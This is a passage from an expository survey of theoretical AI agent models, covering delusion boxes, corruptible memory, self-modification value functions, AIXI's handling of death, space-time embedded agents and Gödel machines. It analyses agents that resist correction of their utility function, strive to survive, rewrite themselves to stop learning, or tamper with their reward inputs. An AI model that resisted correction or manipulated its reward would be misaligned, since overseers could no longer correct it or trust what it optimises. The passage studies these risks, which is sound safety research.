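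The equivalence between the reward-seeker and the survival agent applies to agents that know their environment, and Ring and Orseau only suppose that learning agents would come to behave similarly. It also depends on what the replacement program does. A reward-seeker with a delusion box protects its code only to the extent that this protects its reward, so it would lose nothing if the replacement kept the box at 1, whereas the survival agent would still resist the change. In the Simpleton Gambit, the reward-seeker takes a sufficiently good offer, while the survival agent refuses every offer.

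The other agents are harder to classify. The goal-seeker might look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal without the box. The prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for dangers, which leads to prediction errors, and not watching, which risks its destruction. The knowledge-seeker must also keep its code intact to go on learning, but survival alone gives it no new knowledge, so Ring and Orseau argue that it never reduces to a survival agent.

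### Corruptible memory

AIXI chooses each action based on a complete and accurate history. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked what happens if the environment can alter that history while the agent's code stays intact.

An agent with a deterministic policy can sometimes detect that its memory has been changed. It recomputes what it would have done at each step of the remembered history, and any mismatch proves that the record was altered. But Orseau and Ring also prove that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to time. Their environment lets the history grow by $N$ steps, deletes the later half of those steps, alters the last remaining observation and starts again. The agent finds no mismatch because every remembered action is still what it would have done given the remembered observations before it. With $N = 10$, after 1,000 steps the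 memory holds only about 500 steps and contains about 100 alterations.

An agent with a reliable clock could detect this trick, because the record is too short. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that the environment can still deceive reward-seekers and prediction-seekers infinitely often. In some environments these agents settle into behaviour that a program can predict, and the environment can then write a false history of the right length that contains the right actions. Encryption does not solve the problem in general, because the memory is part of the environment and not every environment lets the agent encrypt it.

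According to the same paper, the environment can deceive a knowledge-seeker with a clock only finitely often. If the agent's actions were predictable, it would consistently avoid some action, and it could never distinguish two environments that differ only in the result of that action. This would contradict a theorem that the agent eventually learns its environment if the environment is deterministic. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument, because an environment might be able to turn a true history into a false but consistent one without predicting the agent.

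They do prove that with corruptible memory a random policy can be better than every deterministic one. One environment where this happens has two actions and keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records the action the agent takes at the second step, and from then on gives a reward of 1 for the other action and 0 for the same one. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so from then on it gets 0 at every step. An agent that flips a coin gets 1/2 per step on average. AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage when memory is reliable.

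An agent that knows its memory is unreliable has to work out how it might have come to have its present memory $m$. It doesn't know how many steps have passed. It doesn't know what it did earlier either, because that depended on earlier memories that may be gone, and trying to reconstruct its own past choices leads to an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by counting all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely:

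$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_{q}\sum_{t} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\,f_{q,t}(m)$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $f_{q,t}(m)$ is the share of all action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ leaves the agent with memory $m$, and $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is the weight of time $t$, with these weights summing to one. An environment that always writes $m$ contributes its full prior weight. The only reason to weight early steps more heavily is that the sum has to be finite, and Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

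### Three ways to value a self-modification

In these models, the damage often comes from outside the agent, but an agent may also change its own goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to avoid this, since a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it calculates value.

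In their model every action has two parts, an ordinary action and a choice of the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a command to set its utility function to a constant 1. Whether it does so depends on which of three value functions it maximises. Let $u_1$ be its present utility function and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation, and let $u_{k+1}$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ be what action $a_k$ puts in place for the next step:

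$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h_{<k}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h_{1:k}) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h_{<k}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h_{1:k}) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h_{<k}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h_{1:k}) + \gamma V^{\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k})\big]$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of continuing, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the actions. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but expects the new policy to choose the actions.

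Suppose honest play earns 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, for a discounted total of 5. The agent still makes one good move as it switches to a constant utility of 1. After that, all chess moves are equally good to it, and its careless play earns only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

| Value function | Keep $u_1$ | Switch to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
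| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant utility of 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. After the switch, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care even about survival. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident, as a robot might by typing random commands into its own terminal. Finally, they prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal makes only harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that acts equally well.

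The proof of the last result is by induction over time steps. If a successor would respond badly, by the standard of $u_1$, to some percept that could come next, its expected value is strictly lower than the original policy's, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore won't choose it. Any successor it chooses also acts optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice. The guarantee covers only histories that actually occur, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations it will never reach.

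Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assuming that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so the agent stays safe however it breaks ties. This matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which are safe only as long as they happen not to modify themselves. A Gödel machine also rewrites itself only after proving that the change is a strict improvement.

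So self-modification is harmless if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what every modification would do, and they leave how it would learn this to later work. They also assume that percepts do not depend on the agent's code, which rules out Soares's Omega and the Simpleton Gambit, where a change of code brings a reward from outside. Nor does the theorem rule out the agent manipulating the inputs to its utility function. If $u_1$ is the latest reward, a realistic agent has no reason to change $u_1$ but a strong reason to use a delusion box.

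Even where the theorem applies, some of its consequences are unwelcome. If the designers specified $u_1$ wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what they want, the agent may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove the exploration that Thompson sampling and similar methods add, because exploring usually lowers expected utility under the agent's current beliefs.

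### Death as missing probability

The survival agent has an explicit desire to continue existing. AIXI has an attitude to death even though nobody specified one. It comes from the missing probability of the semimeasures in its mixture. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of death after an action as the missing amount:

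$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Martin and colleagues prove that, for a value maximiser, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where its reward is always 0. This is because the sum that defines expected value omits the histories that would have followed death, which has the same effect as including them with a reward of 0.

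Because the value of death is fixed at zero, adding a constant to the other rewards can change what the agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning it changes nothing, because every policy gains the same amount. Here the agent collects the constant only while it is alive. For example, if an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step forever and has a discount factor of 0.9, living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of living to $-4$ but leaves the value of dying at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death whenever some other action has non-zero value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent chooses certain death as soon as an action that causes it is available.

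Adding a constant $c$ to every reward can change the agent's choice even if no reward changes sign, because it adds $c$ times the expected discounted time alive to each policy's value. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, the expected discounted lifetime is 1 for the safe action and 1/3 for the risky one, so the values become $1 + c$ and $2/3 + c/3$. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the agent now prefers the risky action, which is worth about 0.47, to the safe one, which is worth 0.4. If missing probability means ignorance about the future, as in Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, the constant doesn't change the agent's choice, because the rewards in the worst continuation shift by the same constant.

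An agent that must learn about its environment also comes to underestimate the danger it is in. For every risky environment there is a safe one in which percepts have the same relative probabilities but the agent cannot die. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives the safe version more weight relative to the risky one, and it can never observe the death that would reverse this. If each step in the risky version carries a 10 per cent chance of death, surviving 50 steps lowers the odds of that version relative to the safe one by a factor of about 200. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero along its own history, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

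Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest making all rewards negative as a safeguard, so that an agent destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, before it can improve itself into something more dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. Their theorem about seeking death also assumes that the agent knows its environment. An agent that is still learning might first survive several attempts, and each failure would make it more confident that they do not work.

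## Space-time embedded intelligence: the agent as part of the environment's computation

The delusion box and related models each exposed one part of the agent to the world, either its inputs, its code or its memory. In the same 2012 paper that defines the best self-rewriting program for a limited machine, Orseau and Ring expose the whole agent. They first put its code and memory inside the environment but keep an outside computer to run the code, then remove that computer too.

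### The environment supplies the next program

In their model of a self-rewriting agent, a program wrote its successor and the successor then ran. In the space-embedded model, as in their 2011 model of an agent whose code the environment can write, a program can only propose one. At step $k$ the current program $\pi_k$ outputs an action $a_k$ and a proposal $\pi'_{k+1}$. The environment returns an observation $o_k$ and the program $\pi_{k+1}$ that will run next. The value of a program is

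$$V(\pi_k, h_{<k}) = \sum_{a_k,\,\pi'_{k+1}} \pi_k(a_k,\pi'_{k+1}\mid o_{k-1}) \sum_{o_k,\,\pi_{k+1}} \rho(o_k,\pi_{k+1}\mid h_{<k}a_k\pi'_{k+1})\Big[\gamma_k u(h_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{k+1},h_{1:k})\Big]$$

The history $h$ now includes the proposals and the programs received, and the optimal agent is whichever initial program $\pi_1$ has the highest value. Suppose a program can propose a fast successor worth 10 or a slower one, protected by error-correcting code, worth 9. If hardware faults ruin the fast one with probability 0.2 and never harm the slow one, the proposals have expected values of 8 and 9, so the best initial program proposes the slow one.

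Orseau and Ring point out that a space-embedded agent, unlike AIXI and AIXItl, can in principle predict that humans will update its code to give it new sensors.

Only the computing remains outside the world. An oracle, an idealised device with unlimited computing power, runs each program and returns the full result instantly. Running a program therefore uses no time or resources, even if it is as computationally demanding as AIXI.

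Orseau and Ring then simplify the equation. Separate actions and observations turn out to be unnecessary, because the environment can read motor commands out of the proposal and write camera data straight into the next program. Only programs pass between the two sides:

$$V(\pi_k,\ldots) = \sum_{\pi'_k} \pi_k(\pi'_k) \sum_{\pi_{k+1}} \rho(\pi_{k+1}\mid \pi_1\pi'_1\ldots\pi_k\pi'_k)\Big[\gamma_k u + V(\pi_{k+1},\ldots)\Big]$$

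### The environment runs the program

In this shorter equation, only the factor $\pi_k(\pi'_k)$, the probability that the program outputs a given proposal, still comes from the oracle. Space-time embedding replaces it with the probability that the environment, running the program itself, arrives at that result. Both factors then describe the environment, so Orseau and Ring merge them into a single transition from one state of the agent to the next. Their final definition is

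$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<k}) = \sum_{\pi_k \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_k \mid \pi_{<k})\Big[\gamma_k u(\pi_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{1:k})\Big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all programs and $\Pi^l$ contains those of at most $l$ bits. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, does without the recursion and writes the value as one expected sum, which in Orseau and Ring's notation is

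$$V(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_{k\ge 2}\gamma_k\,u(\pi_{1:k})\;\Big|\;\pi_1\Big]$$

In words, one puts $l$ bits into the world, lets the world run, and adds up the discounted utility of what follows. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau describes the problem as finding the best initial configuration of the bits in a memory block on some computer or robot.

The model no longer has a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the program gets. If the program starts a search that takes an hour, one second later the agent is a computer one second into that search, and the rest of the world has also moved on by a second. The program can also act on the device that runs it, for instance by getting a faster processor.

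The length limit $l$ is still needed, but only for the first program, and later programs may exceed it. Without the limit, the best $\pi_1$ might be infinitely long, since it could store a prepared response to every possible sequence of events. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits the programmers are ready to use.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives another version of the game with a heat detector. An agent can take one prize from a box, or run a demanding computation to crack the box and take all ten, but producing too much heat destroys the prizes. The Legg-Hutter measure cannot represent this game, but Orseau and Ring's model can. In their model, a program that takes one prize scores 1, a program that overheats scores 0, and a program that cracks the box slowly enough to stay cool, if the hardware allows it, scores 10.

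The comparison is between different first programs, each with its own expected outcome, so it also doesn't require working out what an agent would have got from an action that its own program rules out. That question produced 0/0 in the case of the five-dollar bill.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The first program sets the initial colours of a square of $\sqrt{l} \times \sqrt{l}$ cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. A critical pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it.

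The best first program keeps the heart alive longest on average, with later steps discounted. Suppose the discount weights fall by 1 per cent per step and sum to one. Gliders arrive from the north-west in half of the possible surroundings and from the south-east in the other half. A square with a fixed shield on its north-west side preserves the heart for ever against gliders from the north-west, which is worth 1, but loses it after 50 steps to gliders from the south-east, which is worth 0.39. Its value is therefore about 0.70. Another square detects the first glider and moves a shield to that side. This works nine times in ten, and the heart lasts 50 steps when it fails, so the value is about 0.94.

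The second square wins because it learns where the danger is, although nothing in the definition rewards learning. It also needs more cells, so if $l$ is too small to hold the detector and the movable shield, the fixed shield may be the best program.

### Where the goal and the agent are

The utility function $u$ appears in the definition of $V$, but the winning program need not represent it. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied carried their utility function with them and could replace it. Here $u$ belongs to whoever ranks the programs, so rewriting the program cannot alter it. A rewrite can still produce a program that no longer serves $u$, but the first program's value already includes that loss.

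Even when $u$ is outside the program, it may be a poor description of what the designers want. If they define utility by a number in the agent's memory, the best first program may write a high number there. They have to define it by the state of the world instead, which is easy for a heart made of cells, because the laws of that world also act on cells. Soares gives a harder case, an agent whose score is the amount of diamond it creates. In diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others, but the best model of the world may be quantum-mechanical and contain nothing labelled "atom". The utility function can't be evaluated until someone identifies what in the model corresponds to atoms.

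The environment can change the agent's boundary as well as its program. Once the environment starts to run, the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the agent's parts may mix with their surroundings. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest reading $\pi_k$ at later steps as whichever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. If utility is the number of live cells on the whole grid, $\pi_k$ covers the whole grid, even though $\pi_1$ was only $l$ bits. Whether an agent has died then depends on what counts as the agent, which the definition leaves open.

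The model also leaves the agent little room to choose, because the environment computes everything its program does. Orseau and Ring therefore attribute genuine choice only to the programmers who select $\pi_1$, though they add that the programmers are themselves part of the environment. This is awkward for the definition, since a $\rho$ that fully modelled the programmers would already predict which program they install. Comparing that program with the ones they will not install would raise the five-dollar bill problem again.

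### Environments that punish one program

An environment that contains the agent's code can react to the code itself. For any program $\pi$, there is an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1 at every time step. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeking agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. The argument requires only the first of their two steps, in which the oracle still runs the code.

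The agent cannot necessarily escape the penalty by rewriting itself. Rewriting works if the environment checks the current program, but an environment that stores the first program can keep penalising its successors. The penalty does not depend on the agent's behaviour, since a program that differs from $\pi$ in one irrelevant instruction, and takes exactly the same actions, gets the full reward.

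No dualistic environment can do this, because it receives only the agent's actions and so must treat two programs that act alike in the same way. The guarantee that Kim and Lee proved for AIQI depends on this equal treatment. Once the agent's code is embedded in the environment, no such guarantee holds for a class that includes the punishing environments.

It does not make the optimal agent $\pi^*$ impossible, because $\pi^*$ only has to do best on average under one $\rho$. If $\rho$ is a universal mixture, an environment that punishes only $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so its weight is $2^{-K(\pi)}$ up to a constant factor, which is negligible for a program with a complexity of 1,000 bits. Simple environments that penalise a whole class of programs, such as Soares's heat-sensitive box, matter far more.

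*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) also uses averaging. Its environments can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in other situations. An agent's score is its average over all such environments that are computable and keep total reward within fixed bounds, with the usual weights $2^{-K}$. Two agents that act identically in every situation they could reach may get different scores, because an environment can base rewards on what each would do in a situation it never reaches.

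In one of their examples, a button is present on a quarter of the turns. Pushing it gives a reward of 1 and leaving it alone gives $-1$. On the other turns, the environment simulates the agent with a button in front of it, and gives $-1$ if the agent would push and 1 if it would not. An agent that pushes every button averages $-0.5$ per turn, and one that never pushes averages $+0.5$. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and all four averaged between $-0.24$ and $-0.50$. In this environment, unlike the one that singles out one program, an agent could discover something useful by reasoning about its own dispositions. The embedding is still only partial, because the environment can simulate the agent's program but does not run or change the real one.

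### A specification without a method

When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself changes the world, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids this problem. It ranks each program by the utility expected from placing it in the environment, and the best program handles self-reference as far as is useful.

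This works as a definition, but it helps only someone who can do the ranking from outside. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the same equation describes the goal of an agent deciding what its next version should be. Such an agent has to reason about its successors from within, so the problem returns.

Using the equation also requires $\rho$, and the Game of Life gives an idea of how much knowledge that is. Each cell depends on its immediate neighbours, so a prediction $k$ steps ahead depends on every cell within $k$ cells. Predicting a 10 × 10 square over 1,000 steps therefore requires the initial colours of about four million cells. With the discount weights used above, later steps carry less than 0.01 per cent of the total weight. For a heart that stays in the square, someone with this knowledge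 could therefore find an almost optimal program by simulating all $2^{100}$ starting squares. This would take about $10^{30}$ simulations, even though the agent has only 100 bits and the world's laws and initial state are fully known.

For the real world, Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". They mention one relevant fact, that our universe lets intelligent patterns last for a long time, partly because of protective skulls. A designer could start from a universal mixture and add such facts, but Soares objects that a definition that takes $\rho$ as given sheds little light on how an agent inside the world should form its beliefs. He lists what a theory of that would have to settle:

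- which worlds count as possible, given that present-day physics may be wrong
- what it means for a world's computation to contain a particular program, since almost all computations do not contain it
- how to score an agent's learning when the world can change the agent's internals
- which of the possible worlds count as simple.

Considering only worlds that take little computation does not help. Soares considers a predictor that, like AIXItl, limits its candidate programs to $t$ steps of computation per turn. The predictor takes more than $t$ steps to run, so any world that contains it does too, and the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

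Leuenberger partly answers the question of containment, using an earlier idea of Hutter's. A complete hypothesis consists of a program that computes the universe and a second program that finds the agent in it, and the prior depends on their combined length. The second program matters because a very short program can print every possible string, and so contains every agent, but pointing to one agent in that output takes about as many bits as describing it directly. Leuenberger says finding efficient approximations would require a new direction of research.

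Wyeth and Hutter have a more basic doubt. They accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. For example, the best $l$ bits on a computer in an engineer's office might be a brilliant program or a persuasive letter to the engineer, who would then do the work. The equation ranks both by their results, so it does not distinguish intelligence in the program from intelligence in its surroundings.

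Orseau responds to this kind of complaint in the interview with Muehlhauser by saying that the framework covers stones as well as agents because the real world does, and that the real world is to blame if the framework is hard to use. This is a fair defence of the model's realism, but it doesn't answer the complaint. One can derive from AIXI's equation that its predictions converge and that it may stop exploring, whereas Orseau and Ring's equation implies almost nothing about the winning program until somebody supplies $\rho$ and $u$.

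Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the framework's lack of assumptions both its strength and its problem, because without observations there is nothing from which to compute $\rho$. Hibbard's alternative restores actions and observations and has the agent learn from its own record how its results depend on its resources. There is some precedent in chess, where one can roughly predict an improved program's rating from its search depth before building it.

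Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if their embedded agent's surroundings affect it only through its input cells, it faces a standard reinforcement learning problem in which it sees only part of the world's state. They also replace the arbitrary utility function with "interactivity", which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. These additions let them prove that an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning, which Orseau and Ring's definition does not imply. The result depends on the choice of goal, since a shield that never learns can be optimal when the goal is to keep a heart alive.

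## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Orseau and Ring's definition requires someone outside the world to rank the possible first programs. A Gödel machine instead evaluates possible rewrites of its own program while it runs, and makes a rewrite only after proving that the change will raise expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

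### The parts of the machine

The machine is a computer with a lifetime of $T$ steps. Its memory holds a program $p$, which at first has two parts that share the processor. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite, a program called *switchprog* that may overwrite any part of $p$, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The usual measure of what is worthwhile is

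$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

where $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment's responses. In the terms used so far, $u$ is a value, the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life. It includes the cost of computation, because time spent on proofs is time in which the machine could have earned reward.

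A proof needs axioms, and Schmidhuber puts six groups of them into the initial program:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward axioms give the costs of instructions and the values of inputs. One might add 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty and string axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits.
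- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at the first step, including $p$ itself. This is not circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs with a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. No instruction can add an incorrect step. One instruction turns the current contents of memory into a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine can then use what it reads from memory, including its observations of the world, in its proofs without having to derive it.

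The search ends when a technique proves a target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with this one bit set as shown". If the switchbit is 1, the machine runs *switchprog* at time $t_1$, and if it is 0, the machine continues with $p$. Once the machine has the proof, it checks that $t_1$ is still in the future, sets the bit to 1 and waits until $t_1$ to run *switchprog*. The rewrite may then change everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

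### Why a switch counts as globally optimal

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that taking the first provable improvement is optimal in a particular sense. If the axioms are consistent and $u$ can be written formally, running the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the target theorem already compares switching now with leaving the switchbit at 0, in which case the machine goes on running $p$, including the searcher and any rewrite the searcher would find later.

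Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 per hour. It has found program A, which earns 2 per hour but contains no proof searcher. If it waits, it will find program B after 10 more hours, and B earns 3 per hour. Switching to A is worth 200, while waiting is worth $10 + 270 = 280$, so the target theorem for A is false and true axioms cannot prove it. A version of A that kept the searcher and still found B after 10 hours would be worth $20 + 270 = 290$, and the machine could switch to that.

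But if B is 70 hours away, waiting is worth only $70 + 90 = 160$. The machine may then switch to the version of A without a searcher and never find B. "Globally optimal" means better than anything the present searcher would produce in time. A program can meet that standard and still be far from the best one that exists.

Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a later rewrite might undo the benefits of the first. The utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of every rewrite that follows, so a single proof covers them all. Such a proof may have to rely on what the successor will prove, but a machine cannot in general prove that the proofs of a successor as strong as itself are sound.

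The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom wrongly states that a lever gives a reward of 1 per press, the machine may find a valid proof that it should replace its solver with a program that presses the lever for ever, and that rewrite would be disastrous.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, with $\ge$ in place of $>$, so that the machine may make any change that provably does no harm. In his example, an agent's fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shop closes at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is at least as good as not leaving, and it can work out the details on the way. Small rewrites like this are often easier to justify than a new program.

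### Comparison with AIXItl

AIXItl also searches for proofs, but its proof search, its limits on time and length, and its rule for choosing among programs are fixed. A Gödel machine can change its solver, its searcher and the way they share the processor. It can add theorems to its axioms to save work, and it can change its utility function if it can prove that the change is better according to the current one. It may also improve its hardware. Suppose it will run for 100 years and could spend the first 10 building a computer that doubles its rate of reward. The remaining 90 years would then yield as much reward as 180 years at the old rate, compared with 100 years' worth if it kept its old hardware.

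These freedoms are limited because *switchprog* is itself a computable program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change raises utility from a proof that the agent can decide a task outside the class its resources allow.

AIXItl and the Gödel machine also require different proofs. AIXItl needs a proof that a program never overestimates its own value, after any possible history. A Gödel machine only has to prove that, from its present state, making a rewrite now is better than not making it now, and it doesn't have to calculate the value of either option. It can show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change without knowing how much reward it will ever earn. A Gödel machine could even use AIXItl as its first solver. In a world where pressing a lever is always rewarded, a machine with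 suitable axioms could quickly prove that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous preparatory search and start pressing the lever.

The initial proof search takes much less computation than AIXItl's, though still a lot, because it searches for programs that write proofs, and a short program can write a long proof. The searcher gives each such program, or proof technique, of $\ell$ bits a share of about $2^{-\ell}$ of its time. In phase $i$ it runs each technique whose share is at least $2^{-i}$, for $2^i$ steps multiplied by that share. A 60-bit technique that needs about a million steps ($2^{20}$) finishes in phase 80, after at most $2^{81}$ steps in all, which would take about a month on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. If the resulting proof is 10,000 bits long, AIXItl would have to check every string up to that length, and there are more than $10^{3010}$ of them.

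With a 100-bit technique, however, the month becomes about 84 billion years. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order because the factor $2^{\ell}$ does not grow with the difficulty of the task. He also notes that the machine can reduce this factor by rewriting its searcher. But it must find the proof for that first rewrite with the original searcher. He leaves open which theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms to shorten this search.

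### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, however much time it has, and with limited time it also ignores those whose proofs it cannot find. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either, but this is unconvincing because people often adopt changes on good evidence. An engineer who tries two programs on a thousand typical problems has reason to prefer the faster one, without proof that it will be faster on the next problem. Later designs therefore replace proof with testing. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, requires a statistical certificate for each change, because proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems with noisy data.

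A further difficulty is that stronger environment axioms allow more proofs but are more likely to be false. The axioms can be as weak as "some computable process produces the inputs" or as strong as a complete prediction of the world. If they specify only that the world is computable, without giving probabilities, the machine can prove very little, since almost any change in behaviour would make it do worse in some computable world. Adding probabilities makes more changes provable. In the earlier two-step choice between Left and Right, a machine that had the payoffs and their probabilities as axioms, and whose solver always chose Left, could prove that trying Right first is worth 1.3 instead of 1.2, ignoring the time the proof takes. It can therefore decide to explore, but that decision depends on probabilities that somebody wrote into the axioms, just as AIXI's choices depend on its prior.

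### Changes from outside and tampering with inputs

According to Orseau and Ring, a Gödel machine cannot predict how the environment will change its program. This fits Schmidhuber's detailed design, in which the environment writes to an input area and the hardware axioms describe how the rest of the memory changes. This design also suggests a worse problem. If a technician alters one bit of the program, the machine may read a value that contradicts the one its axioms imply. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove a target theorem for any rewrite.

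As a partial remedy, Schmidhuber suggests that realistic versions use probabilistic axioms, because real hardware makes errors. A prediction made with probability 0.999 is not contradicted when it fails once. Such axioms could also allow for outside interference, but only of the kinds the designers thought to describe.

Proofs also do not stop a reward-seeking machine from tampering with its inputs. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not install a bogus utility function that gives it huge rewards, because it would have to prove the change useful by its present utility function. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues has the same protection and the same weakness. The reward axioms attach value to input bits, so if the machine can prove that some device will hold those bits at 1 for ever, it has a proof in favour of using the device. A delusion box turns any reward-based task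 into one of Schmidhuber's "uninteresting environments", in which the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action for ever and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, found that the original specification was awkward to program. It summed rewards over future time steps without saying how the machine represents them, and it did not spell out how the switchbit relates to the program that the bit activates. They replaced the time steps with continuations. A continuation is a data structure that describes what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C or D depending on the result of B". The revised target theorem compares two of them:

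$$u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \textit{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\textit{scheduler}\}\big)$$

The scheduler is the routine that alternates between solver and searcher, so the right-hand side means carrying on as before. The machine's present state is $\bar s$, and $s$ is a future state it is evaluating. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber stress that the utility function must come from $\bar s$. If it came from $s$, the machine could approve a rewrite using the utility function that the rewrite installs, as the hedonistic agent does.

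They describe two ways to search. The machine can generate a candidate rewrite and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it settles the inequality or runs out of time. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms until one matches the target. They also propose "gödelizing" existing software by adding a searcher to it. They say this is always harmless, since a computer twice as fast would make up for a searcher that takes half the processor time. They warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine towards a poor program, and false axioms could do the same.

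In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink described Sleight, the platform for the Gödel machine. Sleight is a programming system whose programs can inspect and change their own code and internal state as they run. On a desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. The Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". Steunebrink was encoding the system's own rules of operation in a program that the system runs, so that the program could reason about them, and he thought he might meet theoretical obstacles.

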